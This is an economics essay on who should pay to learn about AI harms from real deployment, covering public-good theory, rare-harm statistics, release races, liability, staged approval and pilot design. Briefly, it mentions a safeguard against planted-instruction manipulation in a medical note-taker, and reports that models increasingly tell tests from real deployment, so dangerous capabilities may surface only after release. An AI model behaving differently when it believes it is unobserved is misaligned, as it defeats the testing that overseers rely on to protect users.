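# Who Pays to Learn How to Deploy AI Safely

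## What can only be learned by deploying AI, and why it is a public good

Deployment knowledge is what people learn about an AI system's harms and safeguards from its use in real settings. Developers (the firms that build AI models and products) and deployers (the organisations that use those products, such as hospitals and banks) can both gather it, but doing so takes money and staff time. Competitors and other users can often benefit from the knowledge without paying for it, so each firm has a reason to learn and share less than would be best for everyone overall. Governments, industry bodies and philanthropists then have to decide who should pay, and how.

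Users who find an AI system consistently accurate may come to check its output less closely, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. In the AI Airlock programme, firms test medical AI under MHRA's supervision. Manufacturers often count a clinician's review among their safety controls, so that control may weaken because the product performs well. Testing before release cannot show this, because users build up that trust only by using the system. The issue came up in a discussion of TORTUS, an AI note-taker for medical consultations, which had scored 0.989 for precision in real use, where 1 is perfect. Workshop participants raised it as something to expect, and MHRA did not measure it. The participants discussed review time and the depth of users' edits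 as possible signs of how carefully people were still checking.

Deployment knowledge covers how users' behaviour changes, how often harms occur, which safeguards work outside the laboratory, and which groups of people the harms affect. One Airlock firm, DeepX Health, makes a tool that sorts suspicious skin lesions, and had to work out how to monitor it across skin tones when British data on some of them are scarce. A buyer can know one of these four things without knowing the others. A hospital might know that its note-taker makes errors in one note in a hundred, but not whether the errors cluster among patients with strong accents.

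### Why rare harms need wide use

Suppose a system does harm in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, n uses without harm would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate after such a record.

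A hospital that has used an AI note-taker in 3,000 consultations without a harmful error can be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful error is about 26% in 3,000 consultations and 95% in 30,000.

One case is limited evidence, and the other kinds of deployment knowledge need far more consultations. The hospital needs 600,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the same harm at least once in a group that makes up 5% of its patients. To find out whether a safeguard halves the harm, it needs roughly 470,000 consultations with the safeguard and as many without, under the usual standards for a trial (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at 5% significance). All these figures assume that staff recognise the harm whenever it happens. If they notice one case in ten, the hospital needs 300,000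 consultations, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing one case among all its patients.

A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 matters at the scale AI is now used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If each of them used a system once a week, a harm at that rate would occur 70,000 times a week.

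Software can run 30,000 test conversations overnight, and for many failures that is the cheapest way to find them. But 30,000 test conversations without harm put a bound only on the rate of harm in test conversations, and real ones differ. TORTUS's makers tried two safety mechanisms offline and then on real cases. Both performed as designed offline. The mechanism that removes invented content from notes worked just as well in real use. The other mechanism blocks attempts to manipulate the system through planted instructions. It significantly reduced the system's drift beyond its intended purpose in virtual tests, but had no significant effect in real use because real users were not trying to manipulate anything. Nothing in the offline results indicated which mechanism would carry over. Real notes were also needed to measure a common fault. MHRA reports that about 39% of real notes contained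 output outside the product's intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with guardrails on.

The overnight test is a poor substitute for other reasons too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system may behave differently on the same input from one run to the next, and that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, was published by the US standards agency NIST and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until release. Better tests may narrow the gap, but developers can only make a test more realistic by learning from deployment what real use looks like.

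### Why the benefit goes to others

A public good, such as a lighthouse, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applied these two criteria to AI safety. It found that knowledge about safety is close to a public good, but much of what produces that knowledge is not, because computing power and specialist staff are scarce and whoever pays for them decides who may use them. Similarly, knowledge gained by deploying AI is close to a public good, but much of what is needed to produce it is not.

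| Item | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety engineer's time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Usage logs, tuning data | No | Yes | Club good |
| A safeguard described in print | No | Hardly, unless a patent covers it | Public good |
| A failure reported in the press | No | No | Public good |

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only developers can see: records of users' interactions, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used for tuning, and internal measurements of performance. The list includes both club goods in the table. The public mostly hears about the spectacular cases. When families sued the chatbot company Character.ai, alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, every other maker of companion bots learned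 of the danger for free. But they didn't learn how often it happened, because that requires an exposure count, a record of how many times people used the system. The public usually learns of harms without exposure counts, so it can't calculate their rate.

When people benefit from knowledge they did not pay for, economists call the benefit a spillover. Waiting for others to pay is called free riding. The analysis goes back to two papers about research in general. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) argued that nobody can predict where a basic finding will prove useful. Much of its value therefore arises in markets where the firm that paid for it does no business, so a firm that weighs only its own profits will fund too little basic research. A firm with many product lines is more likely to be able to use what it finds. By the same reasoning, a developer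 that sells to hospitals, banks and schools should have more reason to study its deployments than one with a single product.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why firms cannot solve the problem by selling what they know. Part of the reason is that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. A hospital trying to sell its findings about a note-taker to another hospital would face this difficulty. Information also leaks when a firm uses it and when employees change jobs. Arrow argued that because passing information on costs almost nothing, everyone who could use it should have it free, but then nobody would earn anything by producing it. Patents and trade secrets do not remove this dilemma, because a firm that keeps its information to itself earns a return but leaves the information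 underused. Arrow expected private firms to underinvest in research because it is risky, because they can capture only part of the result, and because the same finding can serve any number of uses at no extra cost. He concluded that the best allocation would need funding from government or some other body not guided by profit and loss.

An economics textbook chapter, *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, cites a variety of studies that put the original inventor's share of the total benefit at one-third to one-half. Suppose a study of a note-taker's errors would cost £3 million and bring benefits of £6 million across all hospitals and developers. A developer that captured a third of the benefits would receive £2 million, so it would decline to do the study, even though everyone together would be £3 million better off. A developer that captured half would break even. The share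 for deployment knowledge could well be lower, because the textbook figure is for innovations, which firms can usually sell, while a finding about harm seldom has a buyer.

Arrow's argument needs two amendments to fit AI in use. First, the shortfall should lie in analysis and follow-up more than in raw data. Arrow noted that information often arises as a by-product of ordinary business, and developers accumulate usage logs whether or not they care about safety. Turning those logs into findings costs money, for instance to follow up patients and see whether a wrong note led to a wrong prescription. Second, Arrow's inventor wants to be paid for a discovery, but a developer that discovers a harm may invite a lawsuit by publishing it. Strauss and colleagues describe the secrecy around logs as an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition. If they are right, developers might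 still publish nothing even if a funder covered the whole cost of the research.

Terence Kealey has objected to this whole line of reasoning, arguing that if government withdrew, industry and private philanthropy would support the science society needs, and do so more efficiently. In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson replied that the proposal was "particularly wrongheaded and dangerous". A milder version of Kealey's point has some force for deployment knowledge. Firms have private reasons to learn because harmful products lose customers, and developers do revise their models in response to users' feedback. Formal models of firms' incentives can help determine when those reasons are enough.

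Nelson later had other doubts about the framework. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of the 1959 paper but withdrew its assumption that nobody could patent a basic finding. The courts had since allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins, so whether others can be excluded from using a piece of knowledge depends partly on law, which governments can change. He had also come to think it misleading to explain universities and public laboratories merely as remedies for market failure, since they work in their own ways, which analysts must study directly. And he counted practitioners' experience of "what works and what does not, things that sometimes go wrong" as an important part of what people know about an established technology. That is a fair description of deployment knowledge, and it suggests that a hospital's staff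 may hold as much of it as the developer does.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a public good may make the leading developers feel less responsible for it. They also worry that firms may invest less if they expect to bear the costs and share the results, and that developers will be reluctant to share safety work that also improves their products. They class monitoring tools and incident procedures as work that can be separated from advances in capability, so this last problem is milder for deployment knowledge than for AI safety as a whole. But if a fix makes a note-taker more accurate, the developer will want to keep that advantage.

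### Producing, disclosing, pooling and using

Deployment knowledge does good only after four steps, and each can fail while the others succeed. First, someone has to produce it by watching the system in use, counting the harms and the uses, and finding out what caused what. Second, someone has to disclose it to people outside the organisation. Third, someone has to combine it with what others have found. Fourth, developers and deployers have to use it by changing a product or the way they work with it.

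Pooling records makes rare harms easier to detect. If ten hospitals each use an AI product in 3,000 consultations, and it causes a particular harm once in 10,000, on average about seven of them will see no case and may honestly report that the product is safe. A hospital that sees one case cannot tell whether the true rate is 1 in 3,000 or it was unlucky. Together the ten have 30,000 consultations and, on average, three cases, enough to start an investigation. Even if every hospital conscientiously collects and discloses its evidence, the harm might still go unrecognised unless someone adds up the cases and the number of consultations. To make that possible, the hospitals need a shared definition of an incident, which here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something it was not authorised to do. Rao and colleagues found that common terminology for monitoring was still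 at an early stage, and practitioners told them that shared information on data, model components and incidents was lacking.

Some findings don't need pooling. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that many contributors must build up together from goods that one successful effort can supply to everyone. Harm rates are the first kind, but a safeguard can be the second. If one firm works out how to remove invented content from medical notes and publishes the method, other firms can copy it. A funder might sensibly spread money across many deployers to measure harm rates and concentrate it on a few capable teams to develop safeguards.

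Funders most easily forget that findings still have to be put to use, because the work looks finished once a finding is published. Many businesses build their own products on a developer's model, and those products may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, those businesses put safeguards in place. A firm or hospital with nobody who understands the system will also struggle to apply even a free and well-written finding, so free riders have to invest something of their own.

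### What developers publish

If the economics is right, we should expect developers to publish a lot about testing models before release, where the results help sell the product, and little about harms in use. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model then sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors from each.

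Corporate safety research was increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Universities produced most of the bias research, which is where one would look for evidence on which groups a system harms. In a separate keyword search, high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion accounted for 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Nine corporate papers touched on medical settings. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in deployed products.

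The gap between 4% and 6% is small, which is a reason to hesitate before blaming profit alone. University researchers have no product to protect, yet they also wrote little on these subjects. Lack of access to logs, which Strauss and colleagues stress, is a likely reason, but academic fashion would produce the same figure.

The method also has weaknesses. The keyword search finds papers by subject, which is only a rough guide to whether they studied real use. It counts a paper that tests an unreleased model on hospital questions, but may miss a study of live use that never mentions hospitals or clinicians. Each paper could have only one category, so a study of flattery by chatbots might be placed under alignment and left out of the count of deployment risks. The researchers lacked abstracts for 92 papers and did not collect papers from Meta's own website. They also left out system cards,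 which developers publish alongside new models and which sometimes contain findings from use. The collection stops in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI agents.

The most serious limit is that the researchers could count only published work. A developer that had studied thousands of harmful conversations and kept the results private would look the same in these data as one that had never examined its logs. There is some sign that developers withhold results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Funders could help by paying for new studies if developers are not doing this research. But if developers are doing it without publishing, new studies would repeat existing work, and a duty to disclose would do more.

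## How to judge whether firms will learn too little

A funder can begin with three figures: the study's cost, its value to the party that gains most from it, and its total value to everyone. If the cost exceeds the total value, nobody should do the study. If the cost is less than the value to the party that gains most, that party has a reason to do the study without help. The case for public money is clearest when the cost lies between those two values, because the study is worthwhile but no single party will pay for it.

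Suppose a study of an AI note-taker's errors costs £2 million and is worth £200,000 to each of 40 hospitals. Together they would gain £8 million, four times the cost, but a hospital that paid for the study alone would lose £1.8 million, so even a well-run hospital won't do it.

Funders rarely know how much each party would gain, and firms hoping for a grant have a reason to understate their gains. Funders can more easily divide the cost by the total benefit, which gives 25% here, and ask whether any one party could capture at least that share. An inventor who captured the usual third to a half of the benefit would cover the cost, but a single hospital, which captures 2.5%, would not.

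A finding is worth something only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a study has a 5% chance of uncovering a fault that is cheap to fix but would otherwise cause £100 million of harm. The developer would have to pay £25 million of that in compensation. The study is then worth £5 million to everyone together but only £1.25 million to the developer, so if it costs £2 million, the developer won't do it. The developer may even prefer not to know about the fault if victims would never trace their injuries to the product without the study.

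### When each firm waits for another

Sometimes several developers would each gain more than the study costs, but each would rather another paid for it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and a short calculation shows how often no one funds the study.

Suppose the study costs c and, if at least one of n developers does it, gives each of them a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Each developer decides independently and pays for the study with the same probability p.

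1. A developer that pays gets b − c for certain.
2. A developer that waits gets b if at least one of the others pays, and nothing otherwise. The chance that all n − 1 others wait is (1 − p)^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] on average.
3. If paying were worth more than waiting, every developer would pay, and if it were worth less, none would. They leave the matter to chance only if the two are equal, which requires (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.
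4. The study goes undone if all n developers wait, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Raising both sides of the equation in step 3 to the power n/(n−1) gives (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the study costs half of what each developer would gain from it, the chance that nobody does it is (1/2)², or 25%, with two developers and (1/2)^(10/9), or 46%, with ten. This chance approaches 50% as the number of developers grows. So the study becomes less likely to happen as more developers stand to benefit, even though its total value rises. Developers can also waste money by duplicating the study. With ten developers, there is a 17% chance that at least two pay for it.

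This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every developer uses the same rule to choose at random whether to pay or wait, and none would gain by being the only one to depart from it. It fits developers of similar size that cannot coordinate. In other equilibria, one particular developer always pays and the rest always wait, so a funder may achieve as much by getting developers to agree on who goes first as by giving a grant. A grant covering half the cost, given to whichever developer does the study, cuts the chance that all ten developers leave it undone from 46% to 21%. But a developer that expects a more generous offer next year has another reason to wait.

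| Who would gain more than the study costs? | What is likely to happen | What a funder can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, even all together | No study | Nothing |
| All together, but no single party | No study | Pay for it, or get those who benefit to share the cost |
| Several parties, each on its own | Each may wait for another | Settle who does it, or pay part of the cost |
| One party on its own | That party does it, perhaps in private | Pay for disclosure, or require it |

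### Why developers can release too early and still learn too little

Releasing a product is also a kind of experiment, and rivals can observe the result. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses the timing of releases with a model of two developers and two periods. Each developer's product may be unsafe, and the two risks are correlated because developers build on similar methods. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period if it is the only one on the market. In the period of its release, an unsafe product creates a liability L for its developer and a harm D to society, where D is at least as large as L. The developer can then withdraw it.

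Releasing a product in the first period shows everyone whether it is safe. A developer that waits can run a beta test, a trial before general release, whose result only that developer sees. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one sometimes passes too. A developer that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

The simplest case is a developer with no rival. Suppose its product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period, the liability for an unsafe one is 1, and both periods count equally. Releasing for only one period would lose 0.2 on average (0.4 − 0.6). Over two periods, releasing immediately gains 0.2, because the developer keeps selling a safe product and drops an unsafe one after the first period. Waiting one period to run a beta test gains 0.1 if the test catches half of unsafe products and 0.28 if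 it catches 80%. The developer therefore waits only if the test catches more than two-thirds of unsafe products.

A rival can influence this decision in either direction. The table shows one developer's average gain, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas, when the two risks are perfectly correlated and the other figures are unchanged.

| First-period choices | Test catches 90%; first mover keeps 90% of the market | Test catches 75%; first mover keeps 55% |
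|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It waits, rival releases | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| It releases, rival waits | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Both wait | 0.14 | 0.07 |

When the test is accurate and the first mover's advantage is large, each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both release and get 0.10 each, although each would have got 0.14 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. When the test is weaker and the advantage is small, each developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both wait and get 0.07 each, although each would have got 0.10 if both had released. A developer that released alone would get 0.02 and its rival would get 0.18, because the rival could free ride on that experiment, learning whether its own product was safe without releasing it. Choi and colleagues call the resulting lack of releases insufficient entry.

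The kind of failure to expect depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. Suppose again that liability equals one period's profit and that the first mover keeps 75% of the market. If the chance of an unsafe product is below 50%, both developers release at once, which is also best for their joint profit. Between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can arise. Between 60% and about 73%, the danger is insufficient entry. Above that, neither developer releases early, which is again best for their joint profit. The failures occur in this order because being first is profitable only if the product is safe. As the risk rises, developers have less reason to race and more reason to let a rival find out whether the product is safe.

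These ranges show where each failure is possible for at least one combination of test accuracy and correlation. They assume that when the developers could settle on either of two outcomes, they settle on the one that is better for both. If each fears missing out, races happen over a wider range. The percentages would be far lower with heavier liability. If the liability L were 99 times the profit, a one-period release would stop being profitable at a 1% chance of an unsafe product.

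Insufficient entry is not a reason to subsidise early release, because Choi and colleagues measure it against the developers' joint profit rather than social welfare. When the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter about equally, they find that society does best if neither developer releases in the first period. In that case, a developer that holds back in order to free ride also benefits the public.

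The model also assumes that a release reveals everything to everyone at no cost. In practice, releases yield findings only if somebody pays for the analysis. A developer racing for market share has a strong incentive to release but little reason to fund a follow-up study that its rivals could use, especially if their products share the same faults. So developers may deploy too much and still learn or share too little. A health service could be using six AI note-takers, all released too soon, without a reliable estimate of how often any of them causes harm. A funder can therefore infer little about learning from how widely products are used, and a grant that speeds up adoption may make the race worse without producing any findings.

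### Liability and staged approval

A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for it. Choi and colleagues work out how much a single developer should pay. Suppose a product would earn its developer £10 million and bring consumers another £30 million if it is safe, but would do £100 million of harm if it isn't. The developer gets a quarter of the benefit. If it also has to pay for a quarter of the harm, £25 million, it will release the product exactly when release is best for society. If it had to pay the full £100 million, it would hold back some products worth releasing. In general, the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the consumers' benefit as a multiple of the developer's profit.

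This model treats beta tests as free, so it doesn't show that liability can get the timing of a release right and still leave research underfunded. Liability of £25 million gives the developer the right incentives to release or wait. But in the earlier example, the developer faced the same liability and declined to do a £2 million study worth £5 million, because it would have paid for the whole study while bearing only a quarter of the harm the study would prevent.

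Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find further limits. In their model, the developer charges users everything the product is worth to them, so C is zero and the developer should pay for all the harm it does to others. This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less and releases products that the regulator would hold back. The developer also ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for, and victims may be unable to show which product hurt them.

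A regulator that taxes expected harm in advance would have to charge optimistic developers more to correct for their optimism, and those developers would then pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose approval in two stages. In the first, the regulator compares the expected harm with the benefit to users. It permits full release at once if the benefit is larger, and otherwise limits the product to a beta test with a set number of users. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the test results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Because the regulator sets the number of users directly, it doesn't need to know what the developer privately believes.

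The right number of users for a test depends on how quickly the chance of getting useful information rises as users are added. In the model, a test on m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which that probability reaches 1, and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 100 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance. Each extra user raises that chance by less than the one before but adds the same expected harm, so the regulator should stop adding users when the information gained no longer justifies the harm.

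Unregulated developers in this model test on too many users because they ignore most of the harm to outsiders. This result doesn't rule out firms learning too little, because the model leaves out the main reasons why they would. It has a single developer, so nobody can free ride on another firm's tests. It also assumes that tests have no fixed cost and that everyone sees the results. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with fixed costs, some products would be neither tested nor released. They also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if a regulator was too pessimistic and set the limit on test users too low, the model would still count that as ideal. Testing is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the product. If a release were irreversible, the regulator could only allow it or forbid it.

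Staged approval has precedents. Guerreiro and colleagues point to the sandboxes that more than 50 regulators have run since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a case of a developer voluntarily limiting use to learn about risks. That example shows that developers sometimes do this unprompted, but not that they share enough of what they find.

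### Whether to wait or to learn by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider whether society should slow the adoption of AI until it knows more. They model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that one will ever come. In the paper's example, people start out thinking there is a 20% chance of a disaster at some point, and that if one comes, it will take 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

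It is then best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. On this path, if the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the gains lie far in the future. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast. These durations rest on severe assumptions, including damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting them.

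Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning comes with time, at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption is crucial for a funder because it means nobody has to pay for learning, so the model can't be used to judge whether firms would pay too little. They chose it partly for simplicity and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for forged videos, but much less so for clinicians who gradually stop checking their notes.

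Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied to them by changing that assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods, and a damage of 4 in each if the technology is harmful. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If it can learn from use and then stop, it should adopt at any chance up to 40%. At 30%, for instance, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.7 in the second, because it continues only if the technology has proved harmless.

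If society cannot reverse adoption, Gans gets a more mixed answer. An optimist should hold back somewhat, in case bad news arrives too late to act on. A pessimist who would otherwise refuse the technology may do well to adopt a little of it to learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait therefore depends on assuming both that society can learn about the technology without using it and that it cannot reverse adoption.

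In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. But his model gives little support for keeping experiments small when society can reverse adoption. In the model, information rises in direct proportion to use, so the best choice is to adopt fully or not at all. The argument for small trials comes from diminishing returns, which Guerreiro and colleagues assume.

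Both assumptions can be right, for different harms. A few dozen notes are enough to find a fault as common as TORTUS's output outside its intended purpose, and the thousandth note adds almost nothing. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 consultations, the chance of seeing a case initially rises almost in proportion to use. A funder should pay for small pilots to find common faults and for careful monitoring of wide use to find rare ones. Laboratory tests serve a narrower purpose because, as Gans notes, they can detect a technology's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour around it.

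### The case that markets do better than this

A developer may be able to charge more for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency bears the cost, not the provider. But a safer model is worth more to the agency, so the provider can negotiate a higher fee and earn something from a benefit its clients would otherwise get for free. Because one improvement serves every client, the provider's return grows with the number of clients. With enough clients, the provider does so much safety work that they don't need to do any.

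The provider doesn't earn the whole gain from its safety data, because its clients keep part of it when they negotiate the fee. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and the value of its data to clients grows with the square root of the quantity. By Tsoy's formulas, it then invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximize the industry's profits, as long as the clients also do some safety work of their own. The clients would pay for more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by taxes on the firms that benefit, could help.

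The argument is persuasive for routine mistakes that cost the client money. If a chatbot keeps promising refunds that don't exist, the agency will notice and pay for a model that doesn't. But Tsoy assumes that both sides know how safe the model is when they agree on the fee, and for many harms nobody knows this yet. A hospital won't pay extra to prevent injuries it never connects with its AI note-taker. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers. The higher fee also gives a provider no reason to tell other providers what it has learned.

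Tsoy finds that competition among client firms makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach the opposite conclusion about developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks). According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that as more developers join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Developers may keep racing even when they expect the result to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The two results are compatible because competition encourages safety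 when a firm's own accidents raise its costs, but discourages it when the first to finish takes the prize and everyone shares the damage.

Large firms can also capture enough of the benefit to pay for a study themselves. In the example of the 40 hospitals, a chain that owned 11 of them would gain £2.2 million and would do the £2 million study without any help. A developer that supplied all 40 would do the same if it could recover slightly more than a quarter of the benefit through its prices. A funder should therefore check who owns and supplies the hospitals before it offers any money. But the chain would have no reason to share its findings with the other 29 hospitals, which would then miss out on £5.8 million of benefit. The funder would therefore do more good by paying the chain to publish its findings than by paying for the study. Relying on large suppliers is also risky, because a fault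 in a product that everyone uses affects everyone at once.

Finally, developers have reason to study usage data because it helps them compete. Choi and colleagues describe a loop in which users' prompts and corrections help improve a model, a better model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. Unusual requests are especially valuable because developers find them hard to anticipate, and some rare failures will turn up among them. However, Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the loop matters less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops improving.

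Even a strong loop favours some kinds of knowledge over others. A developer can see from its logs that a user rephrased a question or gave up, but not that a patient took the wrong dose three weeks later, and learning about that error wins few new customers. The data is also most valuable to a developer when rivals lack it, so the developer has a reason to keep its findings private. A developer that gains more data by being first keeps a larger share of the market afterwards, which makes premature release more likely in Choi and colleagues' model.

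## How to run a publicly funded pilot that others can learn from

A pilot is a limited run of an AI system, in a few places or for a few months, before an organisation commits to using it widely. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 41% of US federal agencies were running small AI pilots and only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. Most pilots help the host organisation decide whether to buy the system, and the host can reasonably pay for that itself. The reason to spend public money on a pilot is that other hospitals, agencies or banks will learn something they can use. Whether they do depends mostly on five decisions that the funder and the host make before anyone uses the system.

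### Five decisions to make first

The first step is to choose a question that many deployers face. Every hospital that might buy a tool for drafting discharge summaries has reason to care whether AI drafts contain more medication errors than the summaries doctors write, and the answer remains partly useful when the supplier changes. Whether the nurses at one hospital like a product matters mainly to that hospital. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations of social programmes, says that one of a funder's main decisions concerns the theory of change, the chain of steps by which a tool is supposed to improve people's lives. The discharge tool is supposed to get the summary to the family doctor sooner, so that the doctor corrects the prescription sooner and fewer patients take the wrong dose. The pilot can measure each of these steps.

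Agencies often settle for easier measures. Ho and colleagues describe the system that US Customs and Border Protection uses to pick out suspicious travellers and cargo. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the system exceeded its target on every measure, including uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of drugs seized, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms.

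The pilot also needs a comparison group, because without one nobody can separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed during the pilot. The fairest way to form one is at random. If every site is going to get the tool anyway, the funder can randomise the order in which sites receive it and use those still waiting as the comparison. When doctors on a ward copy each other's habits, the funder should randomise whole wards, because otherwise the tool will influence doctors who are supposed to be working without it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, call this aligning the unit of randomisation with the interference structure.

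Randomizing by ward rather than by patient yields less information from the same number of patients, because patients on the same ward resemble one another. If m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between wards, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.05, 3,000 summaries from 20 wards provide about as much information as 355 independent ones. The same number from 100 wards provides as much as about 1,220, so a funder with money to spare should usually add sites before adding patients.

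The team then chooses its measures of harm and its stopping rules, and publishes them with a date before it collects any data. A team that tests ten unrelated outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance level, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" of a tool that does nothing. Kelly and colleagues set a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims. Using that level takes about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect, and a funder may not want to pay for them when a tool is easy to withdraw.

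A stopping rule can be simple. Suppose one in 100 summaries written by doctors contains a serious error. A tool as good as the doctors would then make about two serious errors in its first 200 summaries. If the hospital agrees to pause the pilot at six, that tool has less than a 2% chance of triggering the pause, while a tool that makes four times as many serious errors has an 81% chance. The people who judge which errors are serious shouldn't know whether a doctor or the AI wrote the summary. Rules for declaring success need to be stricter than rules for pausing. If the team tests for a benefit five times as data come in and stops at the first result that passes the 5% level, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of passing.

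The fourth decision concerns the right to publish, including when the results are bad or dull. The vendor can have a month to correct factual errors and to ask for a delay while it fixes a security flaw, but it shouldn't have a veto. European law is weak on this point. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, and the authority in charge writes an exit report on what each participant did and learned. That report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. Authorities also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, but a firm can still withhold the details of an embarrassing result. A funder can prevent this by making consent to publication a condition of entry.

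Last, the funder needs to know which specific body will use the result, for what decision, and by what date. The body might be a regulator revising its guidance or a health service renewing a contract. It helps to ask that body beforehand which results would change its decision. If none would, the money is better spent elsewhere. Farming agencies involve users even earlier, by running demonstration farms where neighbours can watch.

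### The UK's AI Airlock

MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which TORTUS tested its note-taker under supervision. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, though some testing and analysis continued into May. Of the 51 applications, 76% came from micro or small businesses, and only 14% were for products already on the market. MHRA accepted seven, chosen as a group to help it understand three problems: how to keep a product within its intended purpose, how to handle updates and monitoring after release, and how to measure the performance of AI that reads diagnostic samples.

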